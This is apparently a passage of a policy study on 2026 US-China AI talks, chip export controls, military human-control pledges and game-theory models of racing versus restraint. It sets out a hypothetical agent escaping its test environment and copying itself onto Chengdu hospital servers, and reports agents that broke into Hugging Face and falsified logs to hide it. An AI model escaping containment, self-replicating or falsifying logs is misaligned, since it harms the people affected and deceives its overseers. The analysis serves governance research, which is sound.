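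The two governments differ most obviously in what they call the technology. The White House said that the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. In a statement quoted by Mint, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. The Chinese government was still writing "AI" in September and November, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that it adopted the American term.

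The disagreement has little practical effect for now, because American officials use "super intelligence" (SI) for all AI. It could matter later if they began to reserve the term for the most advanced systems. China might then classify an accident with an ordinary chatbot as an AI incident, while the United States would not classify it as an SI incident.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also called the talks an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and in the same answer repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. China can therefore cite the talks in support of its UN policy. The United States rejects a central UN role, so it is unlikely to see the talks as a step towards one and can use them as an alternative to UN governance.

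Neither text explains how the incident channel will work. By mid-November the governments had not publicly said which incidents count, who would operate the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor had they said what information a warning must contain. Bessent said that each side should be able to notify the other swiftly, but this would not oblige either side to do so. The agreement will not reach the second step of the scale until the governments accept an obligation to notify each other.

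### From detection to notification

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent on a Saturday night. The agent escapes from its test environment, enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu and copies itself onto several servers. The hospitals lose access to their patient records. For the incident channel to help, the two countries would have to get through six stages:

1. **Detection.** The laboratory has to notice that the agent has escaped. The hospitals' engineers may notice first, but they see only an intrusion from American addresses, which could be the work of criminals or an intelligence agency.
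2. **A report to Washington.** The laboratory has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.
3. **A decision about severity.** American officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough. They can do this quickly only if the two governments have agreed on a threshold beforehand.
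4. **A call to the right person.** Somebody in Beijing has to answer on a Saturday night, understand the message and have the authority to act.
5. **A useful warning.** The Americans have to say when the intrusion started, which systems the agent has reached, whether it is still running and how the hospitals can block it.
6. **A response.** Chinese officials have to help the hospitals isolate the servers, and avoid retaliating while the two governments establish what happened.

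Experts already disagree about the third stage. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu incident would meet both tests, but if the agent had only read a few files, the incident would meet only Triolo's.

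A low threshold would produce more warnings, including false alarms, and would reveal more about each country's developers. A high threshold would protect secrets but might delay a warning until patients had been harmed. The two countries could compromise by sending a brief provisional notice as soon as an agent crosses a border, and a fuller account if it causes damage.

The fourth stage is difficult because most governments have no AI department, as Greer pointed out in September. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Neither country has an obvious choice, because CAISI's place in the US government is uncertain and China has at least three candidates.

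The fifth stage requires the laboratory to share information it would rather keep private. The hospitals don't need the model's weights or training details, but even a short warning could show how the agent broke in, and Chinese intelligence could use the same method elsewhere. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the two governments protect what they share.

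The last stage depends on trust, because Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans had attacked the hospitals deliberately and were calling it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Using the channel for minor incidents first would let officials learn how reliable the other side's warnings are.

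A government also has reasons to stay silent. If it reports the accident, it admits that one of its companies has damaged a rival's hospitals, and the rival may demand compensation or use the case as propaganda. But silence is risky, because the other country's investigators may trace the agent anyway. A government therefore has the most reason to report when both sides expect the accident to be discovered, and the least when nobody outside the laboratory would find the failure.

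Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research, and the two need separate treatment. A government would not use the channel to announce its own attack, but it might warn of one by a criminal group that had stolen a model. Sisson also argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly, and an office designed for routine technical reports might be too slow.

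The American and Chinese armed forces already have more developed arrangements for dangerous encounters than the AI channel, which has no published rules for officials to review. The militaries' crisis communication group met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, and a second group meets every year to review agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

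### The chip rule

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated its announcement 15 November, though many accounts, including the Chinese ones, give 16 November.

American law already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its models remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the law on such rentals had been unsettled, and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

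The new rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre in the world that will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. The same restriction applies to companies from Macau and about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. It can also apply to chips already in place. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer next year, its operator will need American permission.

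The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At the rate assumed earlier for H100s, 750 of them would need more than a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule therefore allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power for smaller projects but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites.

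The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will now often need a licence. It gives 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, as the rule's expected effective date.

The rule shows how little the AI dialogue had changed American policy on computing power. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent therefore led the AI talks with China while his department worked on a rule to limit Chinese AI development. WilmerHale interprets BIS's unusual statement about who wrote the rule as a sign that agencies were divided over whether to issue it. Bessent later played down his differences over chips with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

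The United States had tried to keep advanced chips separate from the AI dialogue. Greer called the chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they had not been part of the September talks. This separation protects the incident channel from a dispute that the two governments can't resolve. It also limits what the dialogue can achieve, because any agreement on the pace of AI development would have to deal with computing power.

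China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two countries could not resolve the matter, according to NDTV. China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month. However, it did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting or withdraw from the AI dialogue. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of preventing further export controls. If so, Beijing would also have a reason to keep the safety talks separate from the chip dispute.

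### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent gave two versions of the military understanding in a television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

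The two versions are different commitments. The drone in the previous section searches for tanks and attacks the first one it finds. The first version would require a human to take part in the decision to attack. The second might not cover the attack, because a strike on one tank would probably not count as a major operation. Under the second version, a general could also order an offensive and leave every individual attack to machines.

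The official Chinese summary doesn't confirm either version. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports the same line from the Chinese summary. Neither report mentions military decisions.

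The United States had not yet published its own readout of the meeting when NDTV's report appeared. About a week later, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* stated that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

Bessent travelled with Trump and was well placed to know what the leaders said, but he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. His account is compatible with Xi's broader remark. The leaders probably did discuss human control of military AI, but the public evidence doesn't show that China accepted a particular commitment. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

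TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The governments would have to define what counts as a major operation and decide what a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved 200 suggested targets in an hour would be involved in every decision but would have an average of 18 seconds for each.

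### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened, the governments had not announced a date. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention a conversation about AI between the presidents but no separate session of officials. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

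Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round. Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in the same speech he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would have been new between the two countries, since China belongs to none of the groups in which American testers compare methods. No public record shows that the exchange happened, and China's summary of the September agreement had not listed testing.

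Experts had expected little from the round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

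Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They would have to deal with the chip rule, unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The new Congress would take office in January, after an election in which Trump's party lost ground, and Democrats were already pressing for stricter chip controls. If the two presidents wanted the incident channel to work before then, the easiest first step would be for each government to name the office that would answer calls.

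## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains it

The demands on the AI-producing states differed greatly across the nine negotiations. The table uses the four-step scale, where 1 is principles, 2 is reporting, 3 is outside testing and 4 is binding law.

| Negotiation | Step asked for | United States | China | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | 1, with plans for 3 | Endorsed every text | Endorsed Bletchley; stayed out of both testing texts | Endorsed every text |
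| Council of Europe treaty | 4, but flexible on companies | Signed, has not ratified | Took no part | EU ratified; UK signed |
| G7 code of conduct | 2 | Accepted | Not a member | Accepted; EU also passed its own law |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | 1 | Refused Paris, endorsed New Delhi | Endorsed both | EU endorsed both; UK refused Paris, endorsed New Delhi |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 1 | Let the resolution pass, then voted against the panel | Supported both | EU supported the Dialogue |
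| WAICO and Pax Silica | WAICO: 4 in form, 1 on safety; Pax Silica: no known safety commitment | Leads Pax Silica | Founded WAICO | Neither joined WAICO; EU joined Pax Silica |
| Standards bodies and testing network | 2 and 3, voluntary | Active in both | Active in standards bodies, outside the network | Both in the network; EU also writes its own standards |
| Autonomous weapons | 4 | Opposed a binding protocol | Avoided a clear position | UK resisted binding rules; EU states divided |
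| US-China talks | 1, or 2 if warnings become a duty | Agreed | Agreed | Not included |

No producing state gave foreign governments a right to test its developers' frontier models in any of these negotiations. The European Commission can demand access to American models, but that power comes from EU law, not from an agreement with the United States.

What a text would change at home is a better guide to whether a state will accept it than the text's legal form. The EU ratified the Council of Europe treaty after passing a law that already met the treaty's requirements. Legal form is a poor guide because China ratified the treaty that founded its own organisation, while the United States refused the Paris statement, which was non-binding.

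The American position changed mainly over time, shifting sharply in early 2025, while China's depended mainly on the forum. China endorsed testing at the UN and promotes it at the ITU, but stayed out of the testing groups that Britain and the United States led. The EU's position varied least, and Britain took the same position as the United States at both the Paris and New Delhi summits.

### Why two states may race when both would rather not

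Most theories that could explain these patterns predate AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why states that want the same outcome often fail to reach it. No higher authority enforces states' promises, so a policy that benefits a state when its rivals cooperate can ruin it when they don't.

Jervis used two games to explain this. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all wait for the stag, but one who leaves to chase a rabbit spoils the hunt for the others. Everyone prefers the stag, so only distrust can prevent cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so trust alone is not enough for cooperation.

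Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain the development of frontier models or to race. The numbers below are invented and show how much each state values an outcome:

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |

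In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Inspection can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, and the rival then races too, cutting the cheater's payoff from 5 to 1. The cheater's expected payoff is 5 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. Honest restraint yields 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is greater than one half. If the chance of detection is 30%, a state will cheat because cheating yields 3.8, but at 70% it will not, because cheating yields only 2.2.

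Inspectors must also detect cheating quickly. If the cheater gains enough of a lead before it is caught that its payoff after detection is 2 instead of 1, its expected payoff is 5 − 3*d*, and the chance of detection, *d*, must exceed two thirds to make restraint the better choice. If the payoff after detection is 3, cheating is as attractive as restraint even when detection is certain.

Repetition can help too, as Jervis noted. If the states play every year and one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. Restraint is then the better choice if each state values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff this year. But this assumes there will be a next round on similar terms. A state that expects one breakthrough in AI to settle the contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

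### How hard cheating would be to detect

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) emphasised the ability to tell a rival's cooperation from its defection. With AI, this may be difficult even for a developer. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. A foreign inspector who found such logs could easily mistake an accident for a government's attempt to cheat.

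Detection is also expensive and requires states to give up some secrecy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models the financial cost. In the model, two powers agree to pause frontier development, and each pays for enough monitoring to deter the other from advancing secretly. The agreement can last only while this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

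A pause requires more monitoring as it goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power. A country that cheats in the second year can therefore catch up or pull ahead faster than one that cheats in the first, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Cooperation can then last almost 19 months. It can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the agreement can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much.

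The figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By that logic, the American chip controls could make a pause easier to sustain, because they slow the follower's research. But the calculation leaves out whether the follower would join. China objects to the controls, and a country that thinks an agreement would lock in its inferiority may refuse to take part.

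*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model of two rival blocs and also favours verification. It mainly argues that checks probably make an agreement more stable by preventing a bloc that cheats from building a large lead before the other responds.

Verification could also expose secrets. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model includes only the resources used for monitoring, so it omits this risk. The risk could be high for AI, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones.

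### Trust and relative gains

Some states may see the choice between racing and pausing as a stag hunt. If a race makes disaster likely, winning it could be worth less than a shared pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Even then, a state must trust its rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. In the stag hunt, restraint has an expected value of 4*p* and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds two thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep its word will race, although it would prefer that both held back.

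Concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder still. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state's fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (discussed in Lieshout 1992, *Neo-institutional realism*). On this view, a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more.

Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *w* of what its rival gets. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is now worth 4 − 4*w*. Racing alone is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. Once *w* exceeds one quarter, racing alone is the better outcome, and a state will race even if it trusts its rival completely. (Grieco's own formula subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two payoffs. With that formula the threshold is one third.)

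The same concern means that inspection must be more likely to detect cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of detection must exceed 50% when a state ignores its rival's payoff, about 65% when *w* is 0.25, and 78% when *w* is 0.5. When *w* is 1, the state cares only about the difference between the two countries' payoffs, and no level of inspection makes restraint better than cheating.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar formula to AI, subtracting a weighted measure of the rival's capability from a country's own. It concludes that competing countries will cut safety work to the minimum because that work slows them down. But its formula for national security has no term for the harm of an accident. A country that followed the formula would never slow down, so much of the paper's conclusion follows from this omission.

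Lieshout also found problems with Grieco's argument. A state may accept an ally gaining far more than it does if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy, so the terms of an agreement matter less than how they compare with having no agreement. Grieco's formula also allows more cooperation than he intended. A state that expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60 would still accept if it weighted the gap at 0.7, because its net payoff would be positive (25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5).

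The games are simplifications. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither game normally explains well why states without a common authority come into conflict. Many AI negotiations are also not about whether to race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem.

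The coordination comparison fits the standards bodies well. The United States and China may each prefer their own identity system for AI agents, but companies that trade with both countries would usually rather have either system than two incompatible ones. Once both countries adopt the same system, neither gains much by secretly leaving it, so a shared system needs far less inspection than a pause would. This may partly explain why cooperation continued in SC 42 while governments argued over governance elsewhere.

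### The American reversal

Security competition is most convincing as an explanation where computing power is at stake. The United States and China both dismissed a slowdown but accepted an incident channel, and the United States tightened its chip controls four days before its president met Xi. Grieco and Lieshout together explain fairly well why the two governments guarded their relative positions but cooperated where an accident could hurt both.

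The theory explains the American reversal of 2025 less well. Jervis argued that a state can take risks to cooperate when being cheated would not hurt it much. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. In early 2025 the United States had roughly five times China's share of known AI supercomputing power. With that margin, Washington could safely have endorsed a declaration, but it refused to sign the Paris statement and later voted against the UN panel.

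Jervis offered two possible answers. One is that leaders respond to the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual position. The other is that a strong state may use its security to exploit others instead of cooperating. Both are plausible here, but they make the theory hard to test, because a large lead could then explain either cooperation or refusal.

The texts also had little effect on the balance of power. Signing in Paris would not have changed the supply of chips to China or to American companies. The administration did worry about influence. According to CSIS, it saw governance by international bodies as an obstacle to innovation and to the spread of American values in its contest with China. But that contest was already under way when the Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and led a UN resolution, so rivalry helps explain how American officials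 justified the refusals but not why the refusals began in 2025.

### Agreements that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may keep most of their agreements because the agreements are easy to keep. They were responding to scholars who had found high compliance with treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly mattered.

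They compared the mistake to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. If the school cuts rehearsals and the number of mistakes stays the same, the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and seldom spend years on one they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain from cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger punishment. In their illustrative model of two states with 100% tariffs, two periods of punishment can support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

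This fits most of the agreements that AI producers have accepted. The declarations contain few specific duties, and the Council of Europe treaty lets a state choose how to deal with its companies. WAICO has no known testing duty. The producing states' good compliance so far is therefore weak evidence that they would comply with a treaty on outside testing.

The argument also explains why the EU looks more willing than the others. Because of the AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty required little change from the EU, but it would require more from a country without such a law. Still, the EU's record gives some support to the scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised, who blamed most failures to comply on unclear rules and limited capacity instead of deliberate cheating. The EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because its standards committees had fallen behind.

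Shallow content does not explain the refusals, however. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, even though it would have committed them to almost nothing. Britain said it refused because the text was too vague on governance and security, the opposite of the objection one would expect from a state avoiding burdens.

Britain's endorsement of a vaguer text in New Delhi makes that explanation doubtful. Its wish to stay close to Washington explains both decisions more easily, but two-player games cannot represent a state that follows an ally. More generally, governments seem to consider which ideas and other signatories a signature would associate them with, as well as what it would require of them. Even when a text requires little, a government may dislike what it says.

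### Negotiating at home and abroad

Governments also have to satisfy people at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game at two tables. A leader negotiates with foreign governments at one and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

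A small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator who can credibly say that the legislature would reject a proposal may force the other side to concede. American officials used this argument during the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, warning that any treaty needed the votes of 67 senators. In Strasbourg, domestic limits gave the Americans the same kind of advantage on private companies and the European Commission one on national security.

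The same limits make promises less reliable. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it can't keep its word because people at home refuse to go along. The unratified American signature on the Council of Europe treaty is neither kind of defection, but governments that made concessions to get it have learned that an American signature may mean little without the Senate's consent.

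Foreign pressure can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany, Japan and the United States all changed policy, and Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the change. American tariff threats may have similarly helped the European companies and governments that already wanted to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

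Putnam's approach explains the Paris refusal less well, because a president does not need the Senate's approval to endorse a declaration, and this one did not require any company to change its behaviour. The administration's supporters may have disliked a text about inclusion and the environment, but supporters' political tastes can be used to explain almost any decision.

### A new president or a different forum

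The simplest explanation of the American reversal is the change of government in January 2025. Jervis listed such changes among the basic obstacles to cooperation, because leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". The timing fits, since the United States voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and against one a year later. It also stopped endorsing the REAIM texts on military AI.

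However, Donald Trump's first administration accepted the kind of text that his second refused. As CSIS points out, the first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, welcomed similar principles from the G20 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Trump's return to office explains the timing of the refusal, but a full explanation must also include his administration's new priorities, such as its campaign against diversity policies and its plan to spread American standards through exports.

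The change of administration also does not explain everything that happened afterwards. The second Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi text, stayed in the testing network and opened talks with China. The Biden administration had resisted a central role for the UN. Successive administrations agreed on more than their speeches suggest, particularly that the United States should make the decisions about American companies.

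China's answers varied even though it had no comparable change of leadership. Forum shopping is a better explanation, since China has more support in the UN and WAICO than it would in a group of American allies. China's objections to testing seem to have depended on who would run the tests. At the UN in 2025, Chinese officials said that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

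The United States also prefers forums where it has more influence, but it relies less on votes. According to CSIS, a July 2025 executive order made it an explicit aim of American AI exports to get countries worldwide to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. A country that buys an American system accepts many of its technical rules without negotiating them. Forum shopping explains why both powers founded their own groups, though it explains little about how strict their rules would be. Neither has used its own group to propose outside testing of frontier models.

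### Human control in Shenzhen and Geneva

In November 2026 the United States told two audiences different things about military AI. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump agreed with Xi that humans should take part in major military decisions. American diplomats opposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week.

The two positions are compatible. The understanding with Xi is so vague that Downs and colleagues would call it shallow. It also needs no Senate approval, which makes it easy to accept in Putnam's terms. Jervis's theory also suggests that such a promise is easy to make, since a state loses little if it can drop the promise as soon as its rival cheats.

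A Geneva protocol would have needed definitions and ratification, and it might have limited how the Pentagon revised its own directive. It could also have bound the United States while Russia or China stayed out, which is the outcome worth 0 in the prisoner's dilemma above. Bilateral talks at least include the rival that Washington worries about most, and Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake.

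Because several theories predict the same outcome, the episode can't show which is right. A written US-China agreement with inspections would be a better test. If Washington accepted one but still opposed a similar protocol in Geneva, the forum would matter more than the depth of the commitment. If it refused both, depth would be the more likely obstacle.

### What Washington can promise

Domestic rules limit what the United States can credibly offer abroad. The executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and invites their developers to give the government early access. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly rules out mandatory licences, permits or clearance before release. It also directs the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily coordinate their search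 for software flaws.

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary too. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could improve safety if the companies follow through, and an outside auditor would go further than many of the declarations do. But a foreign government can't rely on the United States to enforce these measures.

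Suppose Washington promised Beijing that, before any American frontier model was released, a government laboratory would test whether it could copy itself. CAISI has agreements with five developers, but not with Meta. If Meta released an untested model, the United States would have broken its promise even if every official had wanted to keep it. Putnam called this involuntary defection. A careful negotiator would foresee this and promise only to "encourage" testing. Domestic limits can therefore produce the shallow texts that Downs and colleagues described.

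An incident channel has the same weakness. The United States can promise to pass on a warning, but under voluntary rules it may not hear about an accident in time. It could still share what its own agencies discover, and a developer might report quickly to protect its reputation. China would have to decide how far to rely on such a promise.

Some of these limits are the administration's choice, since it can evidently put heavy pressure on developers when it wants to. Its export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A national security memorandum that month ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

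Export controls and contracts do not give the administration a general power to require safety tests, and Congress would probably have to grant one for it to outlast a single presidency. But the administration made the June order voluntary and did not ask for more authority in it. Putnam warned that a negotiator may present unwillingness to deliver as inability, so foreign governments have reason to ask which they are facing.

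### What Beijing can promise

China, by contrast, has mandatory rules for generative AI services, supported by national standards, and it can tighten those rules without the approval of an independent legislature. If Xi promised that Chinese developers would report serious accidents, his government could order them to. In Putnam's terms, China probably has a larger win-set than the United States on this subject.

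Domestic groups can constrain authoritarian governments too. Putnam used "ratification" for any process by which powerful groups accept or block an agreement, and he noted that the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the armed forces or the ministries that promote industry might resist foreign inspections. Outsiders can rarely observe such disputes, so it is hard to tell whether a Chinese refusal reflects deliberate policy or deadlock between agencies.

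A large win-set is also a disadvantage in bargaining. An American official can turn down a proposal by saying the Senate would reject it, but a Chinese official can't plausibly say the same of China's legislature. Chinese diplomats appeal instead to sovereignty and consensus decision-making, principles that would allow China to refuse an inspection regardless of its domestic law. There is no direct evidence that they chose these principles for that reason, and China's support for both is much older than its AI industry.

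The larger difficulty is credibility, because mandatory rules help other countries only if they can tell whether China enforces them. The same government writes the rules, supervises the companies and decides what to publish. In the prisoner's dilemma, a foreign rival cares about its chance of detecting a violation, which a strict domestic law raises only if the rival can see the results. American rules are weaker, but journalists, courts and Congress make it somewhat more likely that outsiders will learn when a company ignores them.

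China's rules also may not cover what an agreement would need. An incident channel, for example, depends on a domestic reporting system, which both countries may still lack. China could create one faster than the United States, but to persuade Washington that it worked, Beijing would have to share some of the reports, including ones that embarrassed its own companies.
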